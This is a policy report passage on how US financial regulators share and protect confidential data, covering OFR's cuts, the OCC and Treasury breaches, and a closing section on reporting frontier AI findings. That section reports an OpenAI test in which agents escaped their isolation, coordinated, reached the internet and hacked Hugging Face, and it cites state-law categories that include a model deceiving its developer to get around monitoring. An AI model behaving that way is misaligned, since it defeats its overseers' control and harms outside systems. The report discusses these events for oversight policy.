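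A dispute over asset managers shows how this can affect joint work. Asset managers invest other people's money, and the SEC regulates most of the large ones. In September 2013 OFR published a report on the industry at the Council's request. OFR argued that asset managers could spread financial trouble, for example if many funds bought the same investments and then sold them at once. It also complained of gaps in the data, including on accounts managed for individual large clients.

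OFR's report mattered to the SEC because it might have led the Council to put some asset managers under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC invited public comment on the report on its own website, an unusual step for another agency's research. Asset managers and their trade groups attacked the report in their comments.

The Council held a public conference on the asset management industry in May 2014. That December it asked for comments on asset managers' products and activities, which moved attention away from individual firms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the industry and the SEC reportedly defeated, at an early stage, the idea of designating asset managers.

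None of this proves that the SEC withheld data from OFR, but a regulator has a reason to share less if it expects its data to support moving its firms to another supervisor. The SEC knew the industry well and may have been right about some of the report's faults, and an agency that shares data has a legitimate interest in whether the recipient understands them. OFR could have reduced the public quarrel, which did nothing to protect confidential information, by settling more of the factual questions before it published.

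Relations within the SEC were also strained. The commissioners who complained in 2014 about being shut out of Council meetings could reasonably think their own chair might use the Council to pressure them. When the Council recommended new rules for money market funds in 2012, it reportedly acted at the request of the SEC's chair, who could not get a majority of the commissioners to vote for reform.

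Keeping the agencies' other board members and commissioners off the Council limits how many people hear sensitive discussions. H.R. 10, a bill that passed the House but did not become law, would have added them all, with one vote per agency. With all seats filled, that would have added 18 people to the 15-member Council.

However, if only the chair hears about a danger, the commissioners who must vote on the SEC's response may not believe it is serious. The 2011 agreement among the members lets them share information within their own agencies, so the chair could brief the other commissioners while the Council's meetings stay small.

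### Weak routines for finding risks

GAO's 2012 review also described how the Council found new threats through its Systemic Risk Committee, a group of agency staff that generally met every two weeks. Staff suggested risks that might benefit from joint work, and in December 2011 they put forward 40. If the committee agreed that a risk deserved more attention, it assigned an agency to study it. The findings could then go to a committee of senior officials and finally to the Council.

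This process works when somebody has already noticed a problem. It is much less useful when each agency's records look sound. In the example of the ten banks that had bought protection from the same seller, no examiner would have had a reason to put that seller on the list.

GAO recommended that the Council collect and share a common set of risk indicators, which could cover borrowing, collateral quality, late loan payments, and how easily firms could raise cash. The Treasury replied that OFR expected to share some indicators, but questioned GAO's separate advice to clarify which body was responsible for monitoring which threats.

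OFR began sharing a tool called the Financial Stability Monitor with the committee in February 2012, presented a finished version to the Council in December 2014, and gave the members' deputies an update in June 2015. Yet in a 2016 review, GAO found that the committee still relied on participants' expert views to identify new threats, and that monitoring by OFR and the Federal Reserve did not fully inform its work. GAO warned that the committee might miss some risks or find them late. It recommended that OFR and the Federal Reserve regularly share their monitoring results with the committee, and both agreed.

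GAO eventually marked most of its 2012 recommendations as implemented. The table shows four of them, with the status that GAO gives.

| Recommendation | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Share key risk indicators systematically | OFR presented its monitors to the Council and its committees | Implemented |
| Clarify who monitors which threats | OFR and Council staff held regular coordination meetings | Implemented |
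| Keep detailed records of closed meetings | The Council published fuller minutes from June 2014 | Implemented |
| Separate emerging threats from current ones and rank them | The Federal Reserve and OFR developed their own public reports and tools | Not implemented |

The first result is weaker than its status suggests. The Financial Stability Monitor gives a high-level view of risk and would not have pointed anyone to a single fund like Rowan. GAO's explanation also relies partly on the Council's plan to use the monitor more regularly.

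The second recommendation took years to resolve. According to JD Supra's *GAO Says FSOC Needs to Improve Transparency, Accountability, and Collaboration*, Council staff told GAO in 2014 that they had no plans to clarify responsibilities, because the overlaps had not caused problems. When GAO closed the recommendation, it cited OFR's annual report for 2021.

The Council also kept weak records of its reviews of individual nonbank companies. In November 2014 GAO found that it had not recorded how many staff each agency contributed or how long each stage took. The Council then created forms for this information but had not filled them in when GAO checked again. Without such records, the Council would struggle to tell whether an agency was doing its share of the work.

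These weaknesses are hard to justify on security grounds. Agencies could have shared many of the indicators as totals, without naming any firm, and a record of who worked on a review would have made a leak easier to trace.

### Data that did not match

Even willing agencies had trouble combining their data. OFR planned to list the data that member agencies bought, then the data they collected, and finally the data they calculated from both. The first stage took longer than expected, partly because agencies used different names for the same databases. An OFR official told GAO it had been difficult even to write a survey every agency would understand.

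The work had some quick benefits. OFR negotiated contracts that gave the Council's insurance member, who has a very small office, access to expensive private databases. Companies hoped common formats would save them from sending the same data to several agencies in different forms.

Swap data were a particular problem. The CFTC had the data and the legal right to use them, but in March 2013 Scott O'Malia, one of its commissioners, said in a speech that they were not usable in their current form. His staff could not find the positions of the "London Whale," the JPMorgan trader whose enormous bets had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before.

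On March 31, 2014, the CFTC and OFR signed an agreement, announced by the Treasury Department, to improve data quality. They planned to work on the types and formats of data that the swap repositories collected. The partnership made sense because the CFTC had authority over the repositories and OFR had a duty to promote common standards.

Formats matter because analysts have to match records from different sources. Suppose Rowan has a $4 billion swap with a dealer, and each side reports it to a different repository. An analyst can see that the reports describe one contract if both carry the same trade number, but may count $8 billion if each repository uses its own. The analyst could also make the opposite mistake, assuming that two similar contracts are duplicates and deleting one.

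The 2014 agreement dealt with a real obstacle, but it covered only one market and two agencies. The joint rule on data standards that took effect in October 2026 is much broader, though agencies still have to write most of it into their own requirements. Confusing data hinders regulators far more often than it might hinder a thief, and agencies can protect their files with encryption and access controls.

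### OFR's changing budget and staff

An agency that wants to share data with OFR has to negotiate terms, set up a secure transfer and explain its data to OFR's staff. This takes time, which is hard to justify if the staff may soon leave, and OFR's size has changed sharply with each administration.

OFR grew from seven employees in the second quarter of 2011 to 112 in August 2012. It then planned to reach 275 to 300 within three years, but never did. Its staff had fallen from an earlier total of 217 to about 140 when the first Trump administration prepared to lay off around 40 more, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Office of Financial Research Facing Layoffs*. The administration also cut the budget by 25 percent to about $76 million. When OFR told the affected employees in August 2018, its first director had already left and a Treasury official was running it, according to Competition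 Policy International's *US Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*.

The Biden administration rebuilt the office, and the second Trump administration cut it again. These figures come from the Office of Financial Research.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2022 | $76.7 million | 119 |
| 2023 | $98.9 million | 134 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
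| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (planned) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (planned) | $62.0 million | 72 |

The 2025 staff figure counts hours worked over the whole year, so it doesn't show how many people had left by the end of it. The Treasury originally planned to cut the staff from an estimated 196 in fiscal 2025 to 72 in fiscal 2026, made up of 70 OFR employees and two Treasury lawyers to support them. Almost all of the further drop in spending planned for 2027 comes from the end of one-time costs such as severance pay, not from another round of layoffs.

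In May 2025 the House went further, passing a budget bill that would have capped the yearly fees that fund both OFR and the Council at the Council's average budget, about $16 million. Together they expected to spend $136 million that year. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said his version would eliminate OFR. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that the provision could not go in the budget bill, and the final law left it out.

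Scott argued that OFR duplicated other agencies' work, which is a much stronger reason to end its reports than its data collection. The Congressional Research Service gives this argument some support, since the Federal Reserve and academics produce similar research and others could reproduce several of OFR's public monitors. But if OFR were abolished, another agency would have to take over collecting data on bilateral repos, and it is not certain that any has the authority to do so.

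In June 2025, more than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs, signed a letter opposing deep cuts. Feldberg also objected in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, arguing that OFR is most useful when finance is changing quickly and uncertainty is growing. GARP (2026), an association of financial risk managers, reports that Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill in January 2026 to set minimum budgets and staffing for OFR and the Council.

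On March 2, 2026, the Treasury notified OFR's staff of layoffs that it expected to complete by mid-May. OFR had about 100 employees left when the notice went out. Current and former staff told Government Executive that the data team was already down to a few people (*A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*, 2026). One suggested that the administration did not want an early warning system. The Treasury did not comment to the magazine, but in its budget documents it describes the cuts as a way to improve efficiency.

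As of December 2026, OFR still has its legal powers, its funding from bank fees and its repo data. But it plans for only 72 staff, ten of them in the Data Center, and has no Senate-confirmed director. It is unclear whether the Treasury has completed all the layoffs. A Treasury budget summary shows a much smaller reduction in the Council's own staff, from 33 to a planned 30. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* describes Treasury staff presenting the quarterly monitor of financial stability at the Council's September meeting. OFR may have supplied some of the data.

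OFR answered all the Council's research requests on time in fiscal 2025, but that doesn't show how useful the answers were or what the Council might have asked of a larger office. The staff cuts probably do little for security overall. They reduce the number of people who could leak a file, but they also leave fewer people to check data, supervise access and notice when something has gone wrong.

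### Cooperation in smaller groups

The agencies can reasonably defend their record. The Congressional Research Service describes the Council as collegial, with decisions by consensus and no notable open resistance to the Treasury Secretary. No agency has ever used the Dodd-Frank Act's formal process for settling disputes over which agency should regulate a company or product. Agency staff told GAO in 2012 that communication through the Council was broader and deeper than in the groups that came before it, and that they had got to know people at other agencies whom they could call for advice.

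Much of this cooperation leaves no public record, so outsiders may underestimate it. But members may also get along because the president chooses most of them and tends to pick people who share the president's views, or because they avoid subjects that would cause disputes.

Since 2020, smaller groups of members have also worked outside the Council to coordinate the response to risks from money market funds, problems in the Treasury bond market, and stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a 15-member Council may be too cumbersome for such work.

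Smaller groups can be safer too. Using the invented figures from earlier, sharing with three recipients carries about a 3 percent chance of a leak in a year, compared with 9.6 percent for ten. The three may also trust one another enough to share details they would not give to the whole Council.

A small group risks leaving out someone who knows something important. For example, the Council's insurance member told other members how insurance companies used money market funds, which can differ from how ordinary savers do. A group of bank and securities regulators might not have thought to ask about this.

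Sharing a warning also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The Council's 2022 annual report included a box about the risk that rising interest rates posed to banks and others. The following spring, three of the four largest bank failures in US history occurred, largely because of that risk. Regulators had taken no public action in response to the warning. With better data sharing, they might have learned more about particular banks, but they already knew about the general problem.

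### Which frictions protected information

The restrictions on the Council's state members are the best evidence that limiting access can protect information, and also that the limits can go too far. Only a limited number of people could sign the confidentiality agreement that gave them access to Council material. In 2012 the state banking member had four supporting staff from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, and the securities member had two from a similar association. This kept the material within a small group. However, the banking member's staff told GAO that they might have wanted advice from New York's regulators on international issues but could not share Council matters with them.

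The insurance member faced a tighter restriction. State regulators complained to the Treasury Secretary that the member could not seek guidance from other state insurance commissioners, even in confidence. He and his staff also held back in discussions with foreign insurance supervisors because they thought they could not talk about subjects before the Council.

The Council then issued an interpretation of the 2011 agreement that let members discuss a proposal with anyone, as long as they did not reveal certain kinds of confidential information, attribute a non-public proposal to the Council or its members, or disclose members' views. This removed most of the obstacle while still protecting companies. The insurance member could now ask another commissioner how a rule might affect insurers without saying which insurer the Council was worried about.

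According to a statement in the record of a U.S. House hearing, the Council had held 42 meetings, two-thirds of them closed, and its minutes contained no substantive account of what members had said. Council staff had told GAO that they did not intend to keep detailed minutes because members discussed confidential information. The Council could address that concern by keeping detailed records and delaying their publication. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee keeps full transcripts and releases them after five years, and GAO suggested that the Council could do something similar.

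Limits on who may see a named company's data should stay, and so should written promises of confidentiality. Officials who know exactly what the rules allow have less reason to withhold information out of caution. The 2011 agreement helped agencies share more because it assured staff that they would not face penalties for exchanging information under its terms. Treasury officials told GAO that sharing some supervisory information without such an agreement could bring severe penalties.

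## Security failures and the 2026 limits on collecting bank data

Agencies that withhold data for fear of a leak have had more reason to do so since December 2024, when the Treasury disclosed that intruders had broken into its computers. Two months later, the OCC discovered that someone had broken into its staff's email. In July 2026, the bank regulators agreed to take fewer sensitive documents away from banks.

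### The OCC's email system

The intruders used a service account, which runs automated tasks and does not belong to any one employee. Its administrator privileges let them open users' mailboxes. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) traced the logins to a commercial virtual private network, which hides where a user is connecting from. The OCC's public statements don't explain how the intruders took over the account.

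Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed the activity before the OCC did.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 11 | Microsoft tells the OCC about unusual activity |
| February 12 | The OCC confirms the intrusion and disables the account |
| February 26 | The OCC announces an incident affecting a "limited number" of email accounts |
| April 7 | The OCC decides that the breach is a "major incident" under federal security law |
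| April 8 | The OCC notifies Congress, and Bloomberg reports the scale of the breach |
| April 14 | The acting Comptroller, Rodney Hood, writes to bank chief executives |

Most of what is known about the scale of the OCC email breach comes from a draft of the agency's letter to Congress and from unnamed people. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports that hackers had access to about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, dating from May 2023 to early 2025. SC Media's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails of 100 US bank regulators at OCC* gives June 2023 as the earliest date. The accounts belonged to senior deputy comptrollers, international banking supervisors and other staff.

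Hood confirmed in his letter that the intruders accessed both information that banks had provided for supervision and the OCC's own non-public information. The OCC (2025) announced on April 8 that some of this was highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

The harm from the breach is much less certain. In April 2025 the OCC was still checking whether the emails contained bank customers' data and whether any of the material had appeared on the dark web. There appears to be no public report of a bank run, cyberattack or extortion attempt resulting from the breach, and reporters could not establish who was behind it.

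The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike found no sign that the intruders had moved into other OCC systems. Hood still blamed the breach on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". He also promised accountability for any "missed internal findings", which suggests someone inside the OCC may have spotted the weakness earlier.

Many banks did not know about the breach until the press reported it in April, according to S&P Global, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The OCC (2025) had written in its February notice that there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector. Hood's letter came 61 days after the OCC confirmed the intrusion, and the OCC still could not tell each bank what the intruders had seen. It offered banks a list of the email domains involved so they could check what they had sent.

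Some of the material that banks regularly send to regulators could be dangerous if stolen. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025) reports that it includes assessments of weak points in banks' computer networks and the contents of National Security Letters, which can identify the secret targets of counterterrorism and espionage investigations. Bank officials feared that the intruders had obtained both, but the OCC had not told them whether this was so.

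JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information electronically to the OCC. Banking Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Bank of America also paused sharing, while The Paypers reports that it switched to channels it considered more secure. Citigroup, which was under a consent order that gave the OCC tighter oversight of it, made no changes. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup did not send classified information by email anyway.

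David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' decision signalled a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them. This may be too strong, because OCC examiners working inside the banks could still read what they needed, but some of the largest banks had decided for themselves how their regulator would receive information.

The OCC has since tightened its Microsoft 365 settings and hired more outside security firms, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The report also cites two reassuring results. A security firm found no advanced intruder in the OCC's on-premises network in April 2025, but the breached account existed only in the cloud. The Treasury's inspector general gave the OCC's security programme a Level 4 maturity rating, one below the top, for fiscal 2025. The OCC discovered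 the breach that same fiscal year, so a high rating doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

### The Treasury intrusion and OFR

Intruders got into Treasury staff computers using a key to a cloud service that technicians used for remote support, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury workstations hacked by China-linked threat actors*. BeyondTrust, the software company that supplied the service, told the Treasury on December 8, 2024, that someone had obtained the key. The Treasury told Congress on December 30 and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. China denied the accusation.

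Investigators first found about 100 compromised computers. A later Treasury report, described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach*, put the number above 400. The intruders accessed more than 3,000 unclassified files, along with staff usernames and passwords, but did not get into the Treasury's email or classified systems.

The files included policy drafts, travel plans and some internal messages, according to Fortune's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers infiltrated US Treasury Secretary's PC* reports that they also included sensitive law enforcement material, some of it on national security reviews of foreign investments. People familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that the intruders seemed to have taken whatever was on the hard drives they could reach.

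Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the intruders had compromised both OFR and the office that administers sanctions (Taipei Times, 2025). The Treasury did not name the affected offices in its letter to Congress, and no public account shows what, if anything, the intruders took from OFR. An OFR laptop might have held anything from meeting notes to an extract from a confidential data set. OFR keeps its main data sets in its separate analytical environment, and nothing public shows that the intruders reached it, though stolen passwords might have helped them try.

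There is no publicly known leak of data that agencies had pooled through the Council or OFR. This is only mildly reassuring, because the OCC took more than a year to notice intruders in its systems and the public does not know what data left OFR.

In both breaches, the intruders used a tool meant for administrators to reach staff's working copies, which were in mailboxes at the OCC and on hard drives at the Treasury. Neither breach happened because too many agencies held the same file, and an agency that shared with nobody could lose files in the same way. But sharing creates more copies, and if staff at another agency forwarded OFR's joined record on Rowan Fund, OFR would not know which mailboxes held it.

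### FinCEN's untracked users

An audit of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another Treasury bureau, shows how easily an agency can lose track of who sees its data. FinCEN collects reports that banks and others must file under the Bank Secrecy Act, including reports of suspicious transactions, and receives about 88,000 records a day. It is not a member of the Council, but it shares confidential financial data with hundreds of agencies.

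The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data*, issued in February 2026, describes two main ways other agencies get Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) data. Its figures are for 2019.

| | Direct access | Bulk access |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Users search FinCEN's database online | Agencies load complete sets of the data into their own systems |
| Agencies | About 450 | 11 |
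| Users outside FinCEN | About 14,000 | About 35,000 |

If no user was counted twice, 11 agencies accounted for about 70 percent of the outside users. FinCEN let those agencies decide who could open their copies. It kept no list of the users, so the auditors could not use its records to test whether the right people had access. If a suspicious activity report had leaked from one of the copies, FinCEN could not have listed the people who might have seen it.

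FinCEN began making bulk access agreements in 2005 but had no record of why it decided to do so. Its policy required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years. Staff sent questionnaires for this purpose in 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone used the answers.

Written agreements were also missing or outdated. The OCC had bulk access for more than ten years without one, until FinCEN ended that access in 2022. An agreement would have set out the OCC's security duties and the limits on onward sharing. Other agencies had agreements from before 2001 that FinCEN had never updated. Newer agreements require the recipient to report when it removes a user's access, and allow FinCEN to inspect the recipient. FinCEN had put these requirements into separate security rules for every agency, so they still applied to agencies with old agreements. But an agency that relied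 on its signed agreement might not have known about them.

FinCEN also gave the auditors four lists of its recipients, each with a different total. One showed 13 agencies with bulk access and another showed 14, but the true number was 11. In a sample of 53 agencies with direct access, 45 files lacked the form FinCEN was supposed to use to judge whether the agency needed the data. The sample was not statistical, so this proportion may not hold for all the agencies.

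The auditors did not report a leak, and much of their evidence dates from 2019. FinCEN accepted all 14 of their recommendations. It reports that it has updated more than 70 percent of its agreements and now requires a reassessment of bulk access every five years, but the auditors had not verified this work. They expect the changes to bring FinCEN into compliance if it carries them out fully, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

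Agencies working on terrorism, drug trafficking and border security can use bulk access to build their own tools for analysing the data, which FinCEN's search page does not let them do. A complete copy may be worth the risk for some of them, but FinCEN had never checked whether this was still true of any particular agency, so it could not show that it was.

One of FinCEN's corrections may have made the data harder to protect. Staff from 11 agencies had been visiting FinCEN's offices to search the data on its computers, also without written agreements. FinCEN responded by closing this programme and moving its users to other kinds of access, shortly before bank regulators moved in the opposite direction.

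### The July 2026 joint statement

On July 16, 2026, the three main bank regulators published the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. It covers "highly sensitive information", their term for examination material whose exposure is especially dangerous. They give four examples:

- diagrams of a bank's technology and networks
- detailed results of penetration tests, in which a bank pays experts to try to break into its systems
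- technical details of specific weaknesses in its computer controls
- plans for replacing its senior managers.

Calder Bank is an invented national bank. Its testers found a way to get from the guest wireless network in a branch to the system that sends the bank's payments. An OCC examiner asks for their report, and the process then runs as follows:

1. The examiner has told Calder's managers at the start of the examination that they may flag highly sensitive material.
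2. The managers flag the test report and explain their concerns.
3. The examiner discusses it with them, then decides whether the report qualifies and how to protect it. If the managers disagree, they can take the matter further within the OCC.
4. The examiner reads the report at the bank, views it directly on the bank's own systems, or accepts a redacted or summarised copy. The OCC can also add protections to the way it receives the report and controls access to it.
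5. If the examiner still needs the report for the OCC's permanent record, more senior supervisors can approve taking a copy. A redacted or summarised version may be enough if it meets the legal requirements.

The bank starts this process but does not control its outcome. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the regulators' clarity that banks can keep control of highly sensitive data in their own systems (*BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance*). This overstates how firm the change is, because examiners can still take the material if they need it. The agencies will have access to it "at all times during an examination", according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). A bank also cannot enforce any part of the joint statement in court.

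The process suits Calder's report. The examiner needs to know that the weakness exists, how serious it is and when the bank will fix it. If the OCC keeps a summary with only those facts, anyone who steals it learns that Calder had a problem but not how to exploit it.

However, the new approach would have protected only part of what the OCC lost in its own breach. The OCC described the lost material as information about banks' financial condition, which is not among the four examples. The list is open, so a bank could flag other documents, but examiners will still need to store their ratings and findings on agency systems. The statement applies to only three agencies, so the SEC, the CFTC and OFR can continue as before. The OCC and the FDIC have also proposed letting banks show examination reports to more outsiders, which would create new copies elsewhere.

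### Whether the files should stay at the bank

*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, makes the fullest case for keeping files at the bank. It argues that once a firm sends a document to a regulator, the firm cannot tell who opens it, who copies it or whether anyone deletes it. A regulator that holds such files from many firms is also an attractive target. If examiners instead read the document in an application that the firm runs, the firm can record each view and block downloads.

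This argument is strong when applied to something like a network diagram. An examiner may need to study it only once, but a thief could use a stolen copy for as long as the bank kept the same network. The argument is weaker for loan data, which supervisors have to analyse repeatedly and compare across banks.

SIFMA wants to restrict data sharing more than the regulators have. It argues that firms should not share penetration test results, detailed network diagrams or the locations of data centres with outsiders at all, though an appendix limits this to cases where exploitation would pose significant operational risks. It also wants firms to withhold succession plans, because it thinks the harm from a leak outweighs any examiner's need to see them. It prefers oral briefings for other security information wherever possible.

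The regulators were right not to go this far. If Calder's examiner could only ask for a briefing, she would depend on the managers to mention the route into the payment system and describe it fairly. Banks with the worst test results would have the most reason to prefer a briefing. SIFMA's framework also extends well beyond network security, recommending firm-controlled access for most internal business data, which it defines to include records about a firm's AI models and their validation.

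Supervisors have good reasons to keep a record even when examiners can read everything. Suppose Calder misses its deadline for fixing the weakness, and thieves use the weakness to steal $300 million. The OCC wants to fine the bank, but Calder's lawyers argue that the test report described only a minor problem. If the OCC never took a copy, it must rely on Calder to produce the original unaltered. An inspector general who asked why the OCC had not acted sooner would have the same difficulty. Judges may also need the documents, as they did when MetLife challenged the record behind its designation.

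A digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a file, could solve part of this problem. The OCC could keep the fingerprint of Calder's report and require the bank to keep the report itself for, say, ten years. If anyone altered the report, its fingerprint would no longer match the one the OCC held. The fingerprint would be useless to a thief. But it would not help if the bank lost the file or failed and left nobody in charge of its records.

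Another problem with firm-run applications is that a bank can learn what interests examiners from the logs of what they read. If Calder's managers saw that an examiner had opened the same three files on payment controls ten times, they could guess what she suspected and prepare their answers. The regulators could ask banks to restrict access to these logs to a security team that does not deal with examiners.

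Collecting less data also leaves agencies with less to combine. Suppose ten banks use the same company for remote technical support, and each bank's network diagram shows that company's software connected to its payment system. Ten examiners each study one diagram on site and leave without a copy. One stolen key, like the one taken from BeyondTrust, might give access to all ten payment systems, but no agency has the records to notice the shared risk. This is the same problem as in the example of the ten banks that had all bought protection from one overstretched seller.

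Examiners could avoid this problem without copying the diagrams by recording the supplier's name and the type of connection on a standard form. An analyst could then count how many banks depend on that supplier. The combined list would still be sensitive, but less useful to an attacker than ten complete diagrams. The agencies would have to decide before the examinations which facts they wanted to compare.

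### Telling banks about a breach

In the same statement, the three regulators promised to tell banks about material breaches of confidential supervisory information. The promise covers examination findings as well as the narrower category of highly sensitive information. Banks already had to report their own serious incidents, a duty the OCC describes in its 2026 report to Congress. Pape (2026) contrasts this duty with the regulators' promise in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*.

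| | Banks' duty | Regulators' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice | The bank's main federal regulator | The affected banks |
| Time limit | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | When the agency has reason to believe a breach has occurred and has determined which banks it affects |
| Legal force | Binding regulation | No bank can enforce it |

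Both sides should give notice as soon as they can, so these are outer limits. The regulators' promise is also subject to "applicable legal considerations", which they do not define.

When the notice period begins matters more than whether it lasts 36 or 72 hours. The OCC confirmed its breach on February 12, 2025, but on April 14 it was still working out which banks' information the intruders had seen. Under the wording of the joint statement, the 72 hours might not have begun for those banks by then. The Federal Reserve's press release describes the limit as 72 hours "after discovery", which would have required notice by February 15. In a case like the OCC's, the two deadlines could therefore differ by two months or more.

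The regulators have some justification for wanting more time. A bank reporting an attack on itself already knows who the victim is, whereas the OCC had to search roughly 150,000 emails to find out. Banks can also take time to determine that an incident is serious enough to report.

But the OCC could have warned banks before it finished its search. In February it could have sent every bank the names of the compromised accounts as soon as it had them, so that each could search its own outgoing mail. A binding rule could require notice in two stages, with a general warning within 36 hours and details for each bank as the agency finds them. Early warnings can cause unnecessary alarm, so the agency would have to make clear in the first notice how little it knew.

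Sharing weakens even the current promise to tell banks about a breach, because OFR and the market regulators have not joined it. If the OCC gave Calder's test report to OFR and intruders stole it there, the joint statement would not commit OFR to telling the bank. The OCC could make prompt notice a condition of sharing the report. Calder could then block the route from its guest network before anyone had time to use it.

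## Which public bodies may receive and share findings about frontier AI

A frontier AI finding is non-public information about an advanced model or its developer that comes from testing, inspection or required reporting. An AI developer may hold a penetration test report much like Calder Bank's, and officials who inspect the developer must also decide whether to take a copy. But a leaked frontier AI finding can endanger people who have never dealt with the developer. The number of people endangered, and for how long, depends on what the leak reveals.

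### What a leak would reveal

| Subject of the finding | Invented example | What a thief could do with it | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a developer protects its models | A route from a contractor's laptop to the servers that store a model | Steal the model | Until the developer closes the route |
| Dangerous tasks a model can do | Transcripts of a test in which a model planned the production of a toxin | Follow the plan, or seek out that model | Possibly for good |
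| Weaknesses a model has found in other systems | A flaw in software that many hospitals use | Attack the hospitals | Until every hospital has updated its software |
| Weaknesses in a model's safeguards | A prompt that makes a model answer requests it should refuse | Misuse the model | Until the developer fixes it, or indefinitely if anyone can download the model |

One incident can produce several of these findings. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well its agents could hack. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face,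 which hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face needed to know at once how the agents had got in. A government body that tracks dangerous capabilities would want to know that the agents could break in, but wouldn't need the details of Hugging Face's weakness. The flaw in OpenAI's isolation was mainly for OpenAI to fix, although a warning would also help other developers with similar test systems. If OpenAI had put all this in one document, each recipient would have received material it didn't need.

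### The attack on HAWK

Findings about other systems are the hardest to assign to a public body, because the people at risk are neither the developer nor its regulator. HAWK was an experimental digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message is authentic. An international team including researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to resist future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST, the US standards institute, was considering it as a standard.

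On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that researchers using its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better way to attack HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model halved the scheme's effective key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each added bit doubles an attacker's work, so a scheme that falls from 128 bits to 64 takes about 18 billion billion times fewer steps to break.

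Anthropic also posted the result on NIST's public forum and thanked the HAWK team for helping verify it, so the designers knew before the public did. They withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Publication did little harm because nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. If a thousand banks had been using it to sign payments, they would all have needed a warning. A warning detailed enough to convince them might also have helped an attacker, and the banks could have taken months to switch to another scheme. Anthropic would have had to choose whom to tell first, and no US law on frontier AI would clearly have required it to tell anyone.

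### What three states require developers to report

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The operative texts are the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), but the section on incident reports has no such delay.

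All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the laws define in almost identical words:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The laws define this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain types.
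- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This is a high threshold. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the first item would not require the developer to report the theft. The HAWK attack would not qualify either, because it caused no harm.

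Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models to the state, normally every three months. These summaries cover unreleased models and could reveal dangerous capabilities well before an incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient of an incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
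| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Permitted later recipients of incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
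| Can officials pass on internal-use summaries? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Who may read reports on internal use | Staff with a "specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" | Staff with a "specific need to know" |
| Security duty on later recipients | None stated | None stated | None stated |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

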